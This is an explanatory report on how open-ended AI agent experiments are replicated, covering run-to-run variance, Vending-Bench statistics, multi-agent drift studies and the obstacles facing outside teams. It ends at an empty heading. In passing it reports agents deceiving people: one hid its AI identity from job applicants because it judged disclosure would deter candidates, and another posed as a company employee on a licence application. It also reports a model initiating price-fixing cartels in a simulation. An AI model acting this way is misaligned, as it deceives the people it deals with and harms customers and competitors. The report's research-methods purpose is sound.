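# Replicating open-ended AI agent experiments across runs, laboratories and model generations

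## What does it mean to replicate an open-ended agent experiment?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (software trained on text, such as Claude or GPT) chooses actions, carries them out through tools such as a web search or an email account, and receives the results before choosing again. In an open-ended agent experiment, agents are given a broad goal, no fixed sequence of tasks, and days or months to pursue it. Companies and researchers have run such experiments since 2023, and more often since 2025. Replicating a study roughly means repeating it to see whether it produces the same finding. Scientists in older fields have argued for decades about what counts as repeating a study, and much, but not all, of what they worked out applies to agents.

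Four cases show the range. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how a Claude model ran a small shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, its developer. In the trading contest Alpha Arena, six language models traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000 each, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Alpha Arena Reveals AI Trading Flaws*. The agents of AI Village, an AI Digest project, have pursued group goals over months. In Claude Plays Pokémon, a Claude model played a video game for weeks and spent about 80 hours stuck in one area. The shop, the contest and the village all involved a live environment, meaning a website, market or audience that exists outside the experiment and changes by itself. A self-contained game does not, and neither does a backtest, which is a trading test on past prices and news.

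*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) classes the shop, the village and the game as open-world evaluations. These typically involve a real setting and very few tasks, each of which would take a person days or weeks. Humans may help the agent past incidental obstacles, and the experimenters judge the result by reading logs closely instead of computing one score. No single feature determines whether a study belongs to the class. Kapoor and colleagues concede that such a study typically has a sample size of one and that outsiders cannot cleanly reproduce it. They accept these limits because they think standardised tests miss much of what agents can do in messy real settings, partly as a result of being standardised.

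The model is only one part of what a second team has to rebuild. The scaffold, or harness, is everything around the model that makes it an agent: prompts, tools, memory and control code. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and harness together. In Project Vend, the scaffold included note-taking tools because the shop's full history would have exceeded the amount of text the model could process at once. Different note-taking tools might well have changed how the agent ran the shop.

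A run is one complete pass through an experiment from its starting state. If agents interact, the whole group counts as one run, so a village of ten agents that lasts a year yields one observation of a village, not ten. A study's headline finding is the claim it is known for, as its authors or the press state it, and it often rests on a single run.

### Reproduction and replication

The standard definitions come from the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). It defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results from the same input data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies of the same question, each with its own data. The National Academies expect reproduced results to show near bitwise agreement in many cases, but treat replication as a matter of degree, with no simple pass or fail.

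Agent experiments fit this division awkwardly. Running an old program on old seismic recordings should produce the same picture, but restarting an agent produces new data even with unchanged code, because the model's outputs vary from run to run. Reproducing an agent experiment therefore means running the original code and configuration again to see whether the reported result recurs, which is already a small replication by the committee's definitions. Only the analysis of a stored transcript, the complete record of a run, can be reproduced exactly.

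A direct replication collects new data while keeping every feature of the original study that researchers believe matters. For Project Vend, that might mean having the same model, with an equivalent scaffold, run a shop from another office fridge. A conceptual replication tests the same claim with a different setting, task or measure. It might, for example, study a travel-booking agent whose customers haggle over refunds.

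The definition of direct replication is weak where it relies on what is "believed to matter", because researchers can be wrong about that. The National Academies committee observes that a study can involve hundreds or thousands of choices, many of them barely conscious, such as whether to shake or stir a flask. *What is replication?* (Nosek and Errington, 2020) gives the example of Otto Loewi, who used frog hearts to show that nerves transmit signals chemically. He and others later failed to get the result again, until physiologists realised that the original experiment had used winter frogs, whose hearts respond differently from those of summer frogs. Small choices can also change the results of agent experiments. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build an iPhone app and submit it to Apple's App Store, which cost about $1,000. Some $975 of that was spent checking whether Apple had finished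 its review, and the team had shortened the interval between checks from the scaffold's default of 30 minutes to five. A second team that kept the default would probably spend much less on the same work.

Nosek and Errington argue that no replication is exact, so repeating the procedure cannot be what defines one. They define a replication as a study for which any outcome would be diagnostic evidence about a prior claim, so a consistent result must raise confidence in the claim and an inconsistent one must lower it. Many so-called conceptual replications meet only the first condition, because researchers count a consistent result as support but dismiss an inconsistent one as a product of the changed setting. Nosek and Errington classify these studies as tests of generalizability, and they consider the distinction between direct and conceptual replication irrelevant at best.

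For agents, the distinction is still useful for describing what a team did. Nosek and Errington themselves grant that staying close to the original procedure is useful while theory is immature, and no theory yet predicts which features of a scaffold will change an agent's behaviour. A team can also apply Nosek and Errington's test by writing down, before it starts, whether a failure would make it doubt the original claim.

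The terms "reproduce" and "replicate" can also mislead readers who compare sources. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, found that some fields use them interchangeably and others use them in directly opposite senses. She traced the reversed usage to a 2009 workshop paper in machine learning, whose author offered little justification beyond "I think it reasonable." The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, adopted the reversed usage in 2016 and later switched its two definitions to match other fields, as it announced in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). Usage also differs in agent research. Kapoor and colleagues use "replicability" to mean that outsiders can check the original analysis using published logs, which fits the National Academies' definition of reproducibility.

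### The run, the laboratory and the model generation

Researchers can replicate an agent experiment across runs, laboratories, or generations of the model that drives the agent. Agreement across each of these supports a different conclusion.

If a team repeats its own experiment with everything held fixed and the results agree, the setup is stable and the reported result was not an accident of one path through the task. Such accidents are likely in open-ended settings. In the survival game world that *ASIWorld* (2026) describes, an agent that spends much of a seven-hour run on a 37-piece shelter may have less time left for dungeons. Someone who reads only that run could mistake a chance turn of events for the agent's preference. *ASIWorld* therefore calls for repeated runs with a fixed version of the world and fixed model snapshots. A model snapshot is one dated, unchanging version of a model,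 whereas a product name may refer to different versions over time. Repeated runs are expensive, however. *Transect* (2026) notes that evaluators of long tasks can afford few runs, so chance and isolated anecdotes can distort their scores.

Results can be stable across runs and still be wrong. The National Academies committee illustrates this with an archer whose arrows land close together in the outer ring of the target. Similarly, ten runs that share a faulty price tool may all show agents setting prices equally badly because of the tool.

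Agreement between laboratories removes some of that worry, because it shows that the result does not depend on one team's choices. The amount depends on what the second laboratory borrowed. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* distinguishes groups that use the original artifacts (code, scripts, data) from groups that develop their own independently. A team that reruns the original scaffold also reproduces its quirks. Teams can also judge the same events differently. In the App Store experiment, humans intervened five times, and Kapoor and colleagues attributed only one intervention to the agent. They attributed a crash of the control software to infrastructure and flagged this as a judgement call. Another laboratory could count that crash as a second agent failure.

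When a finding recurs with a newer model, or with a model from another developer, it applies to more than the system that first produced it. A finding that fails to recur is harder to interpret. Anthropic expected better tools and more capable models to fix many of its shopkeeper's faults, so a later model that runs the shop at a profit would support that forecast without contradicting the original observation. It would contradict only a broader claim, such as that language models cannot run shops. Nosek and Errington note that researchers rarely confine their conclusions to the exact conditions of a study, and that if they did, their claims would be historical ones. Headlines about agents tend to omit the conditions, so readers can't tell which later results would count against the finding.

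An outside team that repeats a study a year later makes a new run in a new laboratory, usually with a new model and often in a market or on a web that has changed. Agreement despite all these changes is impressive, but disagreement is nearly impossible to interpret because any of them could have caused it. One partial remedy is a concurrent control, a comparison model or condition that a team runs at the same time and in the same environment as the one under test, such as last year's model snapshot beside this year's. Another is a shared setup, a fixed, versioned environment and scoring rule on which different teams or models can run. ASIWorld aims to provide this by freezing its world for each season of evaluation.

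### Three sorts of claim

The claim determines which repetitions are worth making. One well-documented run is enough to show that something can happen, and a hundred later runs without the event do not refute it. Kapoor and colleagues base their case for small samples on claims of this sort. They argue that someone who wants early warning of what agents may soon do needs to see a success under favourable conditions and can measure average performance later. They also acknowledge that a single success is little guide to the next attempt if the underlying chance is low. By Nosek and Errington's criterion, a rerun hardly counts as a replication of such a claim, because a failure would barely lower confidence in it.

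A claim that an event happens at rate *p* is a claim about many runs. If the event occurs with probability *p* in each run, independently of the others, the chance of seeing it at least once in *k* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of seeing it every time is *p*^*k*. Anthropic's engineers call these quantities pass@k and pass^k, and give the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts. It has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only about a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. Two teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the agent's reliability from accurate data. The same calculation applies to failures to replicate. The chance that five new runs would all lack the event is about one in a thousand if the true rate is 75%, but 59% if it is 10%. How close two measured rates must be to count as agreeing is a separate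 statistical question.

To show that "cause *X* produces it", researchers must compare runs with *X* to otherwise similar runs without it. Contests between models involve such causal claims, though these are often unstated. If a trading account grows under one model and shrinks under another, the difference may be due to the models, the prompt, or luck, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that results can vary more between runs of one agent than between agents. According to ForkLog, the organisers of Alpha Arena planned to test several prompts and several variants of each model in parallel in their next season, which would begin to separate these explanations.

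### A worked example: the shopkeeper's discounts

The claim "the AI shopkeeper gives discounts when pressed" comes from Project Vend. Customers persuaded the agent, nicknamed Claudius, to issue numerous discount codes over the office messaging system and to give away some goods, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

If the sentence is read as "this can happen", it means that an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, with that scaffold, lowered a price at least once because a customer pushed for it. Confirming this takes both the transcript and the checkout record, because an agent may announce a discount that is never applied at checkout. To contradict the claim, a critic would have to find something wrong with the record, for example that a human operator issued the discount codes or that the instructions required them. A second shop that never gives a discount would not contradict the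 claim.

Read as a rate, the sentence can't be tested yet, because Anthropic reported numerous discount codes but not how many requests Claudius turned down. A second team would have to define pressing (perhaps as asking again after a refusal), decide whether a free bag of chips counts as a discount, and report the share of pressed requests that succeed. It would also need several shops. Claudius let people use earlier discounts to bargain down later prices, so requests in the same shop are not independent, and ten requests in each of five shops would be better evidence than fifty in one. A clearly different share under the same conditions would contradict the original rate. Those conditions include the customers. Anthropic's employees immediately tried to make the agent misbehave, so politer customers could produce a lower rate without contradicting the original.

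Under the causal reading, pressure produces the discounts. To test this, the team needs a second group of customers who send just as many messages and also ask for a discount, but do not insist. Since discounts spread from one customer to the next, the team should randomly assign whole shops, rather than single customers, to the insistent or the easygoing group. More discounts in the shops with insistent customers would confirm the claim. Equal numbers would contradict it, even if both were high, because the shopkeeper would then be giving discounts to anyone who asks.

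Anthropic speculated that the underlying cause was the model's training as a helpful assistant, which had made it far too willing to grant requests. A clean test would have two models run the same shop, differing only in that training, but hardly anyone except the developer could supply such a pair. Outsiders can more easily try the remedy Anthropic proposed, a stronger prompt, but even if the discounts stopped, the cause would remain uncertain. Poor memory could explain part of the behaviour just as well. After one employee questioned the discounts, Claudius announced a plan to abolish the discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

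## How far apart do repeated runs of the same setup land?

Two runs of the same agent usually end differently, so a second laboratory's result counts against the first only if the two results differ by more than the first laboratory's own repeated runs would. Checking this requires someone to run the same setup several times and publish the spread. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* offers one of the few public examples. In this simulation, a model runs a vending machine business for a year, and its score is its final bank balance, averaged across five runs.

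### Where the differences come from

A language model generates text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. At zero it always picks the most likely token, but at any higher setting two runs can differ from the first token onward.

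Setting the temperature to zero does not make runs identical on ordinary model-serving software. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that the order varies mainly because the batch size varies. A server processes several users' requests together, and its software splits up the sums differently depending on how many requests there are at that moment. The text one user receives therefore depends on how busy the server is, which the user can neither see nor control. Many engineers had thought the order varied because parallel processors finish their work at unpredictable times, but the same multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the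 same answer a thousand times in a row.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The most common answer appeared 78 times, so two answers drawn at random would match less than 8% of the time. After the lab rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, adopted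 the same approach.

Each of those answers was only 1,000 tokens long, whereas a model produces 60 to 100 million tokens in one run of Vending-Bench 2, according to Andon Labs. Two runs on an ordinary service are therefore practically certain to diverge, even at temperature zero. A team with its own machines could remove this source of variation, although a different chip or software version may still change the numbers. But a perfectly deterministic rerun only repeats the original run, so to measure how much results vary, the team has to deliberately change the random seeds (the numbers that start the software's random choices).

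The environment also adds variation. In Vending-Bench 2, sales depend partly on the weather, deliveries can arrive late, and suppliers can go out of business, so two agents that begin with identical decisions could still face different problems later in the run.

Small differences then grow, because each choice affects the ones that follow. Suppose an agent can negotiate a supply deal worth $10 a day. The deal adds about $3,500 by the end of the year if the agent negotiates it in the second week, but only about $1,800 if it waits until July. With several agents, the differences also spread from one agent to another. Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, describe this in a simulated town, where each agent's decision changes how the others react and every run follows a distinct course.

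### Comparing two five-run averages

On the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard of September 2026, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,181.87 ± 2,094 and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged $10,936.76 ± 1,181, a difference of $245. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported Opus 5's average as a record. The record stood until GPT-6 Astra passed it with $15,514.70.

How much that gap means depends on whether the numbers after the ± are standard deviations or standard errors. A standard deviation describes how far single runs typically fall from their average, while a standard error describes how far a five-run average typically falls from the average of a very large number of runs. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so here the two readings differ by a factor of about 2.2. Andon Labs does not label the figure on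 the leaderboard. The research institute Epoch AI republishes the scores on a page called *Vending-Bench 2*, which confirms the five-run average but does not define the ± either. Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2*, which covers another Andon Labs test, mentions a standard error in the data from that test's leaderboard. Andon Labs may use the same convention for both tests, but this is weak evidence, so both readings need checking.

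If the figures are standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between the two models is

√(2,094²/5 + 1,181²/5) ≈ $1,075.

The $245 gap is less than a quarter of this. A 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about −$2,400 to +$2,800, so the results don't show which model is better and are compatible with either being better by $2,000. If the figures are standard errors, the interval is more than twice as wide.

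GPT-6 Astra's lead over Opus 5 is $4,333. On the standard-deviation reading, the interval for that difference is roughly $1,800 to $6,900, which is decent evidence of a real lead. On the other reading, the interval includes zero, so even first place on the leaderboard is uncertain.

How many runs would settle a smaller difference? To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ with a conventional test at the 5% level, each model needs about

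n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation of single runs. Combining the two models gives a σ of about $1,700, so detecting a $1,000 gap takes about 46 runs per model. At Andon Labs' figures for the length of a run, that means 2.8 to 4.6 billion tokens for each model. If the true gap were $245, each model would need about 755 runs. Five runs per model give an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it is around $3,400 or more.

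| Calculation | If ± is a standard deviation | If ± is a standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for the gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 | −$2,400 to +$2,800 | −$5,600 to +$6,100 |
| Runs per model to detect a $1,000 gap | 46 | 227 |
| 95% range for the average of five new Opus 4.7 runs | $8,900 to $13,000 | $6,300 to $15,600 |
| 95% range for one new Opus 4.7 run | $7,300 to $14,500 | $2,900 to $19,000 |

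These numbers are rough. Ten runs give an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation, so where the table gives 46 runs, the data are consistent with a true requirement of about 20 to 170. The formulas also assume that final balances roughly follow a bell curve. That may not hold for a model that occasionally goes bankrupt, and five runs are too few to check whether it does.

Claims about how often something happens have the same problem. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a test with competing businesses in which Claude Fable 5 initiated every price-fixing cartel. The post calls this striking but notes that it rests on only five runs, so the testers ran 24 more. If an event occurs in all five runs, its true rate could still be as low as 55%, because an event with that rate would occur in all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). If it occurred in all 29 runs, the same calculation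 would put the rate at 90% or higher.

### The range to expect from a repeat

The last two rows of the table are prediction intervals. A confidence interval concerns the long-run average, whereas a prediction interval gives the range in which new results should fall if nothing about the setup has changed. It is wider because both the original average and the new one contain chance variation. For an original study with n₁ runs, average x̄ and standard deviation s, and a repeat with n₂ runs, the interval is

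x̄ ± t·s·√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

The multiplier t depends on the number of runs in the original study and is 2.78 for five runs. For Opus 4.7, with s = $1,181, five new runs should average between about $8,900 and $13,000, and a single new run should end between $7,300 and $14,500.

The single-run range is wide enough to contain the published average of every model from second to ninth place on the leaderboard. A second team that ran Opus 4.7 once and ended with $8,000 would have no grounds for calling the original result wrong. It would also be unlikely to detect a real discrepancy. If an unnoticed change in the second team's setup had lowered the model's true average by $2,000, almost a fifth, one new run would fall outside the prediction interval only about 22% of the time, and the average of five new runs only about 53% of the time. A single repeat can therefore rarely refute a result of this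 kind, and one that lands inside the interval is only weak confirmation.

When a result falls outside the predicted range, the team still has to find out why. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, lists a score of $10,937 for Opus 4.7 but only $7,971 at the "high" effort setting, which limits how much reasoning the model does. If the lower score is also a five-run average, it falls below the predicted range, which starts at $8,900, although it falls inside the range on the standard-error reading. A laboratory that used the high setting without noticing the difference might report a failed replication even though it had not run the original configuration.

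Replicators should also expect some decline when they pick a study because its result was exceptional. The highest of many noisy averages is probably high partly because of luck, which a new set of runs will not repeat.

### Interacting copies of one model

In these calculations, each run contains one scored agent. In a simulated society, eight copies of a model may not supply eight independent observations, because the copies can influence each other when they talk. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) tested this in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*.

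Each run by Zheng and colleagues had eight agents with the same model, system prompt and settings. The agents differed only in a private brief, which framed a budget problem in terms of one set of values or another. The problem was to divide either $10 million among community projects or $5 million to help a workforce adapt to AI. In the interaction condition, agents talked in pairs for 30 rounds, only with others who had the same brief. In the comparison condition, agents received the same briefs but never talked. All the agents completed the BFI-10, a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets, before and after the run. Zheng and colleagues defined a run's "drift" as the sum of the absolute changes in an agent's five trait scores, averaged over the eight agents.

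The study compared eight interacting runs with five non-interacting ones in each scenario, mainly using the model Qwen3-122B. Interacting populations drifted further than non-interacting ones, by 0.917 in the community scenario and 0.912 in the workforce scenario, or about 0.18 points per trait. In the community scenario, every interacting run drifted further than every non-interacting run. Of the 1,287 ways to divide the 13 runs into groups of eight and five, only the actual division gives so large a difference, hence the reported p-value of 0.0008. In five other model variants, interacting runs also drifted further on average, but with three runs per condition the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, so these results indicate little more than the direction of the difference.

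Besides talking to each other, the interacting agents wrote much more than the agents with only a brief, and they accumulated memories. Zheng and colleagues therefore added a control in which agents had the same briefs, memory system and number of model calls as the interacting agents, but wrote alone. These solo agents drifted by 0.688 and 0.713 more than the agents with only a brief, which is about three-quarters of the extra drift seen in the interacting agents. The interacting agents drifted a further 0.230 and 0.200, but these differences could easily be chance (p = 0.143 and 0.392). This is good evidence that a long history changes a model's answers, but only weak evidence that interacting with other agents adds to the change.

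The result also depends on a questionnaire that psychologists designed for people, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute how reliable such inventories are for language models. Random sampling alone changes the answers. In the community scenario, agents with no brief and no conversation drifted by about 1.19, compared with 1.68 for the interacting agents. When Zheng and colleagues asked the questions again at temperature zero, the differences between interacting and non-interacting agents grew to 1.227 and 1.094, so sampling noise does not explain them. Even so, a shift in questionnaire answers need not mean that an agent would act differently on another task, let alone that it has acquired a personality.

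Agents in a population read each other's messages, which is a better reason than drift to count the population as one unit. An odd idea from one agent in the second round can influence several others by the thirtieth. Zheng and colleagues saw signs of this in the agents' statements of belief, whose wording converged within each interacting group but not among the solo agents. Drift alone doesn't imply dependence, because all eight copies could change independently, as agents that write alone presumably do.

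The standard measure of such dependence is the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is roughly the share of the variation that agents in the same run have in common. When researchers estimate an average, *m* agents in one run are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent agents. The estimates of ρ from these experiments ranged from slightly below zero to 0.129. At the highest value, eight agents are worth about four. If ρ stayed at that value as the population grew, the formula would level off at 1/ρ, or about eight, so even a million agents in one run would be worth no more than eight independent ones. Zheng and colleagues accordingly object to simulations that compute their margins of error from the posts and comments within a single run. For a claim about the population itself, a run remains a single observation however low ρ is. Researchers who want firmer evidence need more populations, and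 enlarging the one they have won't provide it.

### Reproducing a distribution

Abdurahman and colleagues' simulated town shows how to design a study that accounts for variation between runs. Each run simulated three days with 25 agents split into two groups. The researchers inserted statements into the agents' perceptions and memories to control whether the other group seemed to threaten their safety and resources (a realistic threat), their values and traditions (a symbolic threat), both, or neither. They ran each of the four conditions ten times, for 40 runs in total, with a different random seed and a new assignment of agents to groups each time.

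They also took most of the available steps towards an exact rerun, keeping a local copy of the model, recording the seeds, and using the same type of graphics chip throughout. They still state that nobody can recreate the precise utterances and small actions, even with fixed seeds. They expect a rerun to produce an equivalent distribution of behaviour across runs and the same qualitative effects of threat. The 40 runs produced 527,387 logged actions, but the statistical model includes terms for the agent and the run to avoid treating related actions as independent evidence.

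In the main study, realistic threat raised the hourly rate of hostile actions more than symbolic threat did. The interaction between the two was negative, so symbolic threat added almost nothing when realistic threat was already present. The team fitted similar models to three other sets of runs, and the coefficients below (on a logarithmic scale) show how much of this pattern replicated.

| Set of runs | Realistic threat | Symbolic threat | Interaction |
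|---|---|---|---|
| Main study (40 runs) | 0.33 | 0.16 | −0.15 |
| Segregation and unequal group sizes (160 runs) | 0.28 | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| Pilot with strong group identities | 0.11 | 0.05 | −0.13 |
| Agents with varied moral values | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.08 |

Realistic threat had the larger coefficient every time, and the interaction was always negative, but the sizes were less stable. The main study's coefficient of 0.33 has a standard error of 0.06, so a repeat of the same size and precision should give a value between about 0.16 and 0.50. Both values of 0.28 fall within that range, but the pilot's 0.11 does not. The pilot's prompts stressed loyalty to the group, which Abdurahman and colleagues recognised as too close to symbolic threat, so this difference in design may explain the pilot's smaller effect.

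All four sets come from one team, which used Mistral Small because it would express hostility. In preliminary tests, larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 either showed no hostility or refused to behave negatively towards the other group. A second laboratory that reran the code with one of those models would probably get a different distribution, however many seeds it used.

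## Why do outside teams seldom repeat these studies?

Nobody seems to have counted how often outsiders repeat open-ended agent experiments, so the claim that they seldom do rests on individual cases. The clearest are AI-run businesses, where the same company, Andon Labs, was involved in several successive projects. After the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs revised the setup and extended it to Anthropic's offices in New York and London. Andon Labs then opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and a café in Stockholm. It also handled the hardware and software when Wall Street Journal reporters tested a vending machine agent, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

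Outside teams do run their own trials. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that was given 24 hours, $350 and an existing iPhone app with 61 users, and was told to grow the business as much as possible. It finished with $250.50, five more users and no new revenue. The business, time limit and scaffold all differed from those of Andon Labs' shops, so the result is weak evidence on whether the findings from those shops hold.

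### Money and time

Andon Market shows roughly what a faithful repeat could cost. The news site Observer reported that Andon Labs gave the shop's agent, Luna, $100,000 and a corporate credit card, and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The rent alone totals $270,000. Luna estimated operating costs at about $14,300 a month, against revenue of $6,000 to $8,000. At those rates, a second shop would lose between $227,000 and $299,000 in three years. Each shop is one run, so a team that wanted five runs, as in Vending-Bench 2, would need five shops and would spend over $2.5 million over three years, before counting revenue.

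A shorter trial would cost less but could miss late events. Luna first dismissed a worker in August 2026, about four months after the shop opened, so a one-month repeat might not have reached that point. Axel Backlund, a founder of Andon Labs, hopes to run Luna for the whole lease and to try new models as developers release them. A second team would then have to choose which model's period to repeat.

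Cost is a serious obstacle to repeating a staffed-shop study, but it can't be the general explanation, because some real-world studies are far cheaper. The App Store experiment by Kapoor and colleagues cost about $1,000, which many university groups could afford.

### Premises, people and models

Even an outside team with enough money lacks the original setting. Project Vend's customers, for example, were Anthropic's own employees. In April 2026, Anthropic had Claude agents trade goods on behalf of 69 of its employees, according to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a French article that includes a translated Andon Labs announcement. The agents made 186 deals worth about $4,000 in total, and Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. Another company could afford a market of that size, but its staff might bargain differently or know less about Claude.

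Outsiders also need accounts that an agent can use. Luna hired contractors through Yelp and recruited staff on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist. In September 2026, Andon Labs opened a waitlist for Pion, the platform behind its businesses, which gives agents email, telephone, banking and web access. Pion could save a second team months of work, but that team would be using Andon Labs' scaffold, so matching results would be weaker evidence.

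Andon Labs has also tried to make its deployments easier to repeat. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* describes "digital clones", simulations that branch from a real business at some point in its history. Outsiders could use one only if Andon Labs shared it, because the clone depends on data from the real business.

Outside teams also can't buy some of the models they would need. Testing whether helpfulness training caused the shopkeeper's discounts would take two models, one with that training and one without, and only a developer could supply them.

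### Missing materials

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, measured how well outsiders can reproduce results using only published materials. They examined software-engineering studies rather than open-ended agent experiments, and the models in the studies they reran had fixed tasks, such as translating a program from one programming language to another. Their study is still useful here because such experiments are much easier to repeat than one in which an agent runs a shop.

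The sample was 85 papers from two 2024 conferences, 69 of which used OpenAI models. Only 18 of those 69 seemed at first inspection to have complete, working materials, and only five of the 18 proved complete enough to run. Angermeir and colleagues ran each of the five 15 or 30 times, sometimes repeating only part of the original experiments. They considered a published score reproducible if it fell within a range covering the middle 95% of the new results. Two of the five studies reproduced in part, and the other three did not reproduce. The table gives one score from each study.

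| Task | Published score | Middle 95% of reruns | Approximate cost of reruns | Verdict on the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Python code (% successful) | 79.9 | 45.6–55.3 | $450 | Not reproduced |
| Summarising PHP code (quality score) | 19.99 | 16.6–17.0 | $30 | Not reproduced |
| Writing text-search patterns (% equivalent to the correct one) | 11.8 | 7.5–9.2 | $30 | Not reproduced |
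| Finding security flaws (% precision) | 75.2 | 53.1–81.5 | $36 | Partly reproduced |
| Parsing system logs (edit-distance score) | 0.953 | 0.952–0.953 | $40 | Partly reproduced |

The log-parsing replication is the stronger of the two partial successes. It reproduced most of the scores almost exactly, whereas the range for the security task is so wide that many different published scores would have fallen within it.

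Most of the other papers failed for ordinary reasons. Of the 85 papers, 35 came with no code or data, and another 15 had materials too incomplete to recover. Eight identified the model only as "ChatGPT" or "LLM". Among the 18 that had looked promising, six lacked necessary files, six had problems with the versions of supporting software, and five had faulty code. Withdrawn models affected at least four. Even among papers with ACM's badge for reusable materials, half failed the badge's requirements about a year after receiving it.

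Angermeir and colleagues chose not to contact the original researchers, because their help might have biased the results. The researchers might have supplied some of the missing files if asked, so the figures probably understate what a determined team could achieve. The figures also cover only OpenAI models and two conferences. But the reruns cost at most about $450 per study, so money did not keep the team from running the other 13 promising studies.

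Teams running agent experiments have more to publish than teams running fixed tasks. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) calls for complete traces, including what the agent sent to each tool and what came back, and for disclosure of retries and human intervention. Few teams publish all of this, even when the experiment takes place entirely on computers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that carry out scientific research, found that code had been released for 83% of them, but random seeds and execution traces for only 38%. With the code but no traces, a second team can run the program but can't check whether the original run produced the reported number.

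Even a full set of prompts and traces would not fully describe an experiment in a shop. One of Luna's human clerks told IEEE Spectrum, in an interview that Slashdot quotes, "It's almost like I'm running the store". He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. An outside team with a more obedient clerk would be running a different experiment and might not know it. Andon Labs says it monitors every interaction and analyses the traces, but those records may not show what the staff decided for themselves.

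Full release is feasible for some agent studies. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, published its prompts, agent versions and results for every run, along with a file that matches each headline claim to the command that reproduces it. Its agents worked on public flight data, whereas a shop's records contain messages from customers and job applicants, which the shop's owners may have good reason to keep private.

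### Exposing strangers to an agent

A repeat of Andon Market would involve people who never volunteered for an experiment. Luna did not always tell job applicants in telephone interviews that it was an AI, and told an Andon Labs employee that disclosing this would probably deter good candidates. The agent in charge of the Stockholm café posed as an Andon Labs employee when it applied for an alcohol licence. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the worker Luna dismissed had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written.

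Someone has to take responsibility for such decisions. Andon Labs formally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). A university group would need a similar arrangement and normally an ethics committee's approval. The committee might reasonably insist that the agent identify itself to every applicant. This could change who applies and how they treat the agent, so the second study would no longer be a direct replication.

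No team has publicly said that it abandoned a repeat for legal or ethical reasons, so it is uncertain how much these concerns deter outside teams. They don't apply to simulations, where all the customers are software.

### Little credit for an old question

The weak rewards for replication are even harder to document, because researchers rarely announce which studies they decided not to repeat. Angermeir and colleagues note that software engineering has historically lacked a culture of replication, despite recent improvement. A replication of an agent study can also look out of date before it is finished. When Andon Labs began developing Vending-Bench in late 2024, every model tended to get stuck in loops. By May 2025, Claude Opus 4 had beaten the human baseline. An outside team that had spent those months confirming the early failures would have published a correct result that few people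 were still interested in.

Outside teams may get even less credit for a failed repeat than for a successful one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two-thirds of respondents said that limitations of the scaffold might explain a failed run. An outside team that gets a poor result with its own scaffold can expect the same objection, and it can't answer well without the original scaffold.

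Angermeir and colleagues argue that progress in models does not make repeats pointless. If newer models were better at everything, they reason, old results would serve as a lower limit on what models can do. They say their reruns contradict this, because scores fell in both code translation and code summarisation. The translation result is weak support, because the team had to rebuild part of the software and may not have tested a newer model. The original paper did not specify which version of GPT-4 it used. The summarisation result is somewhat better evidence, although the model version was again uncertain. A prompting method that beat the baseline in the original study still beat it for Java but scored below it for Python and PHP. Advice based on the original paper could therefore have misled programmers within about a year.

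### Repeats by the original team

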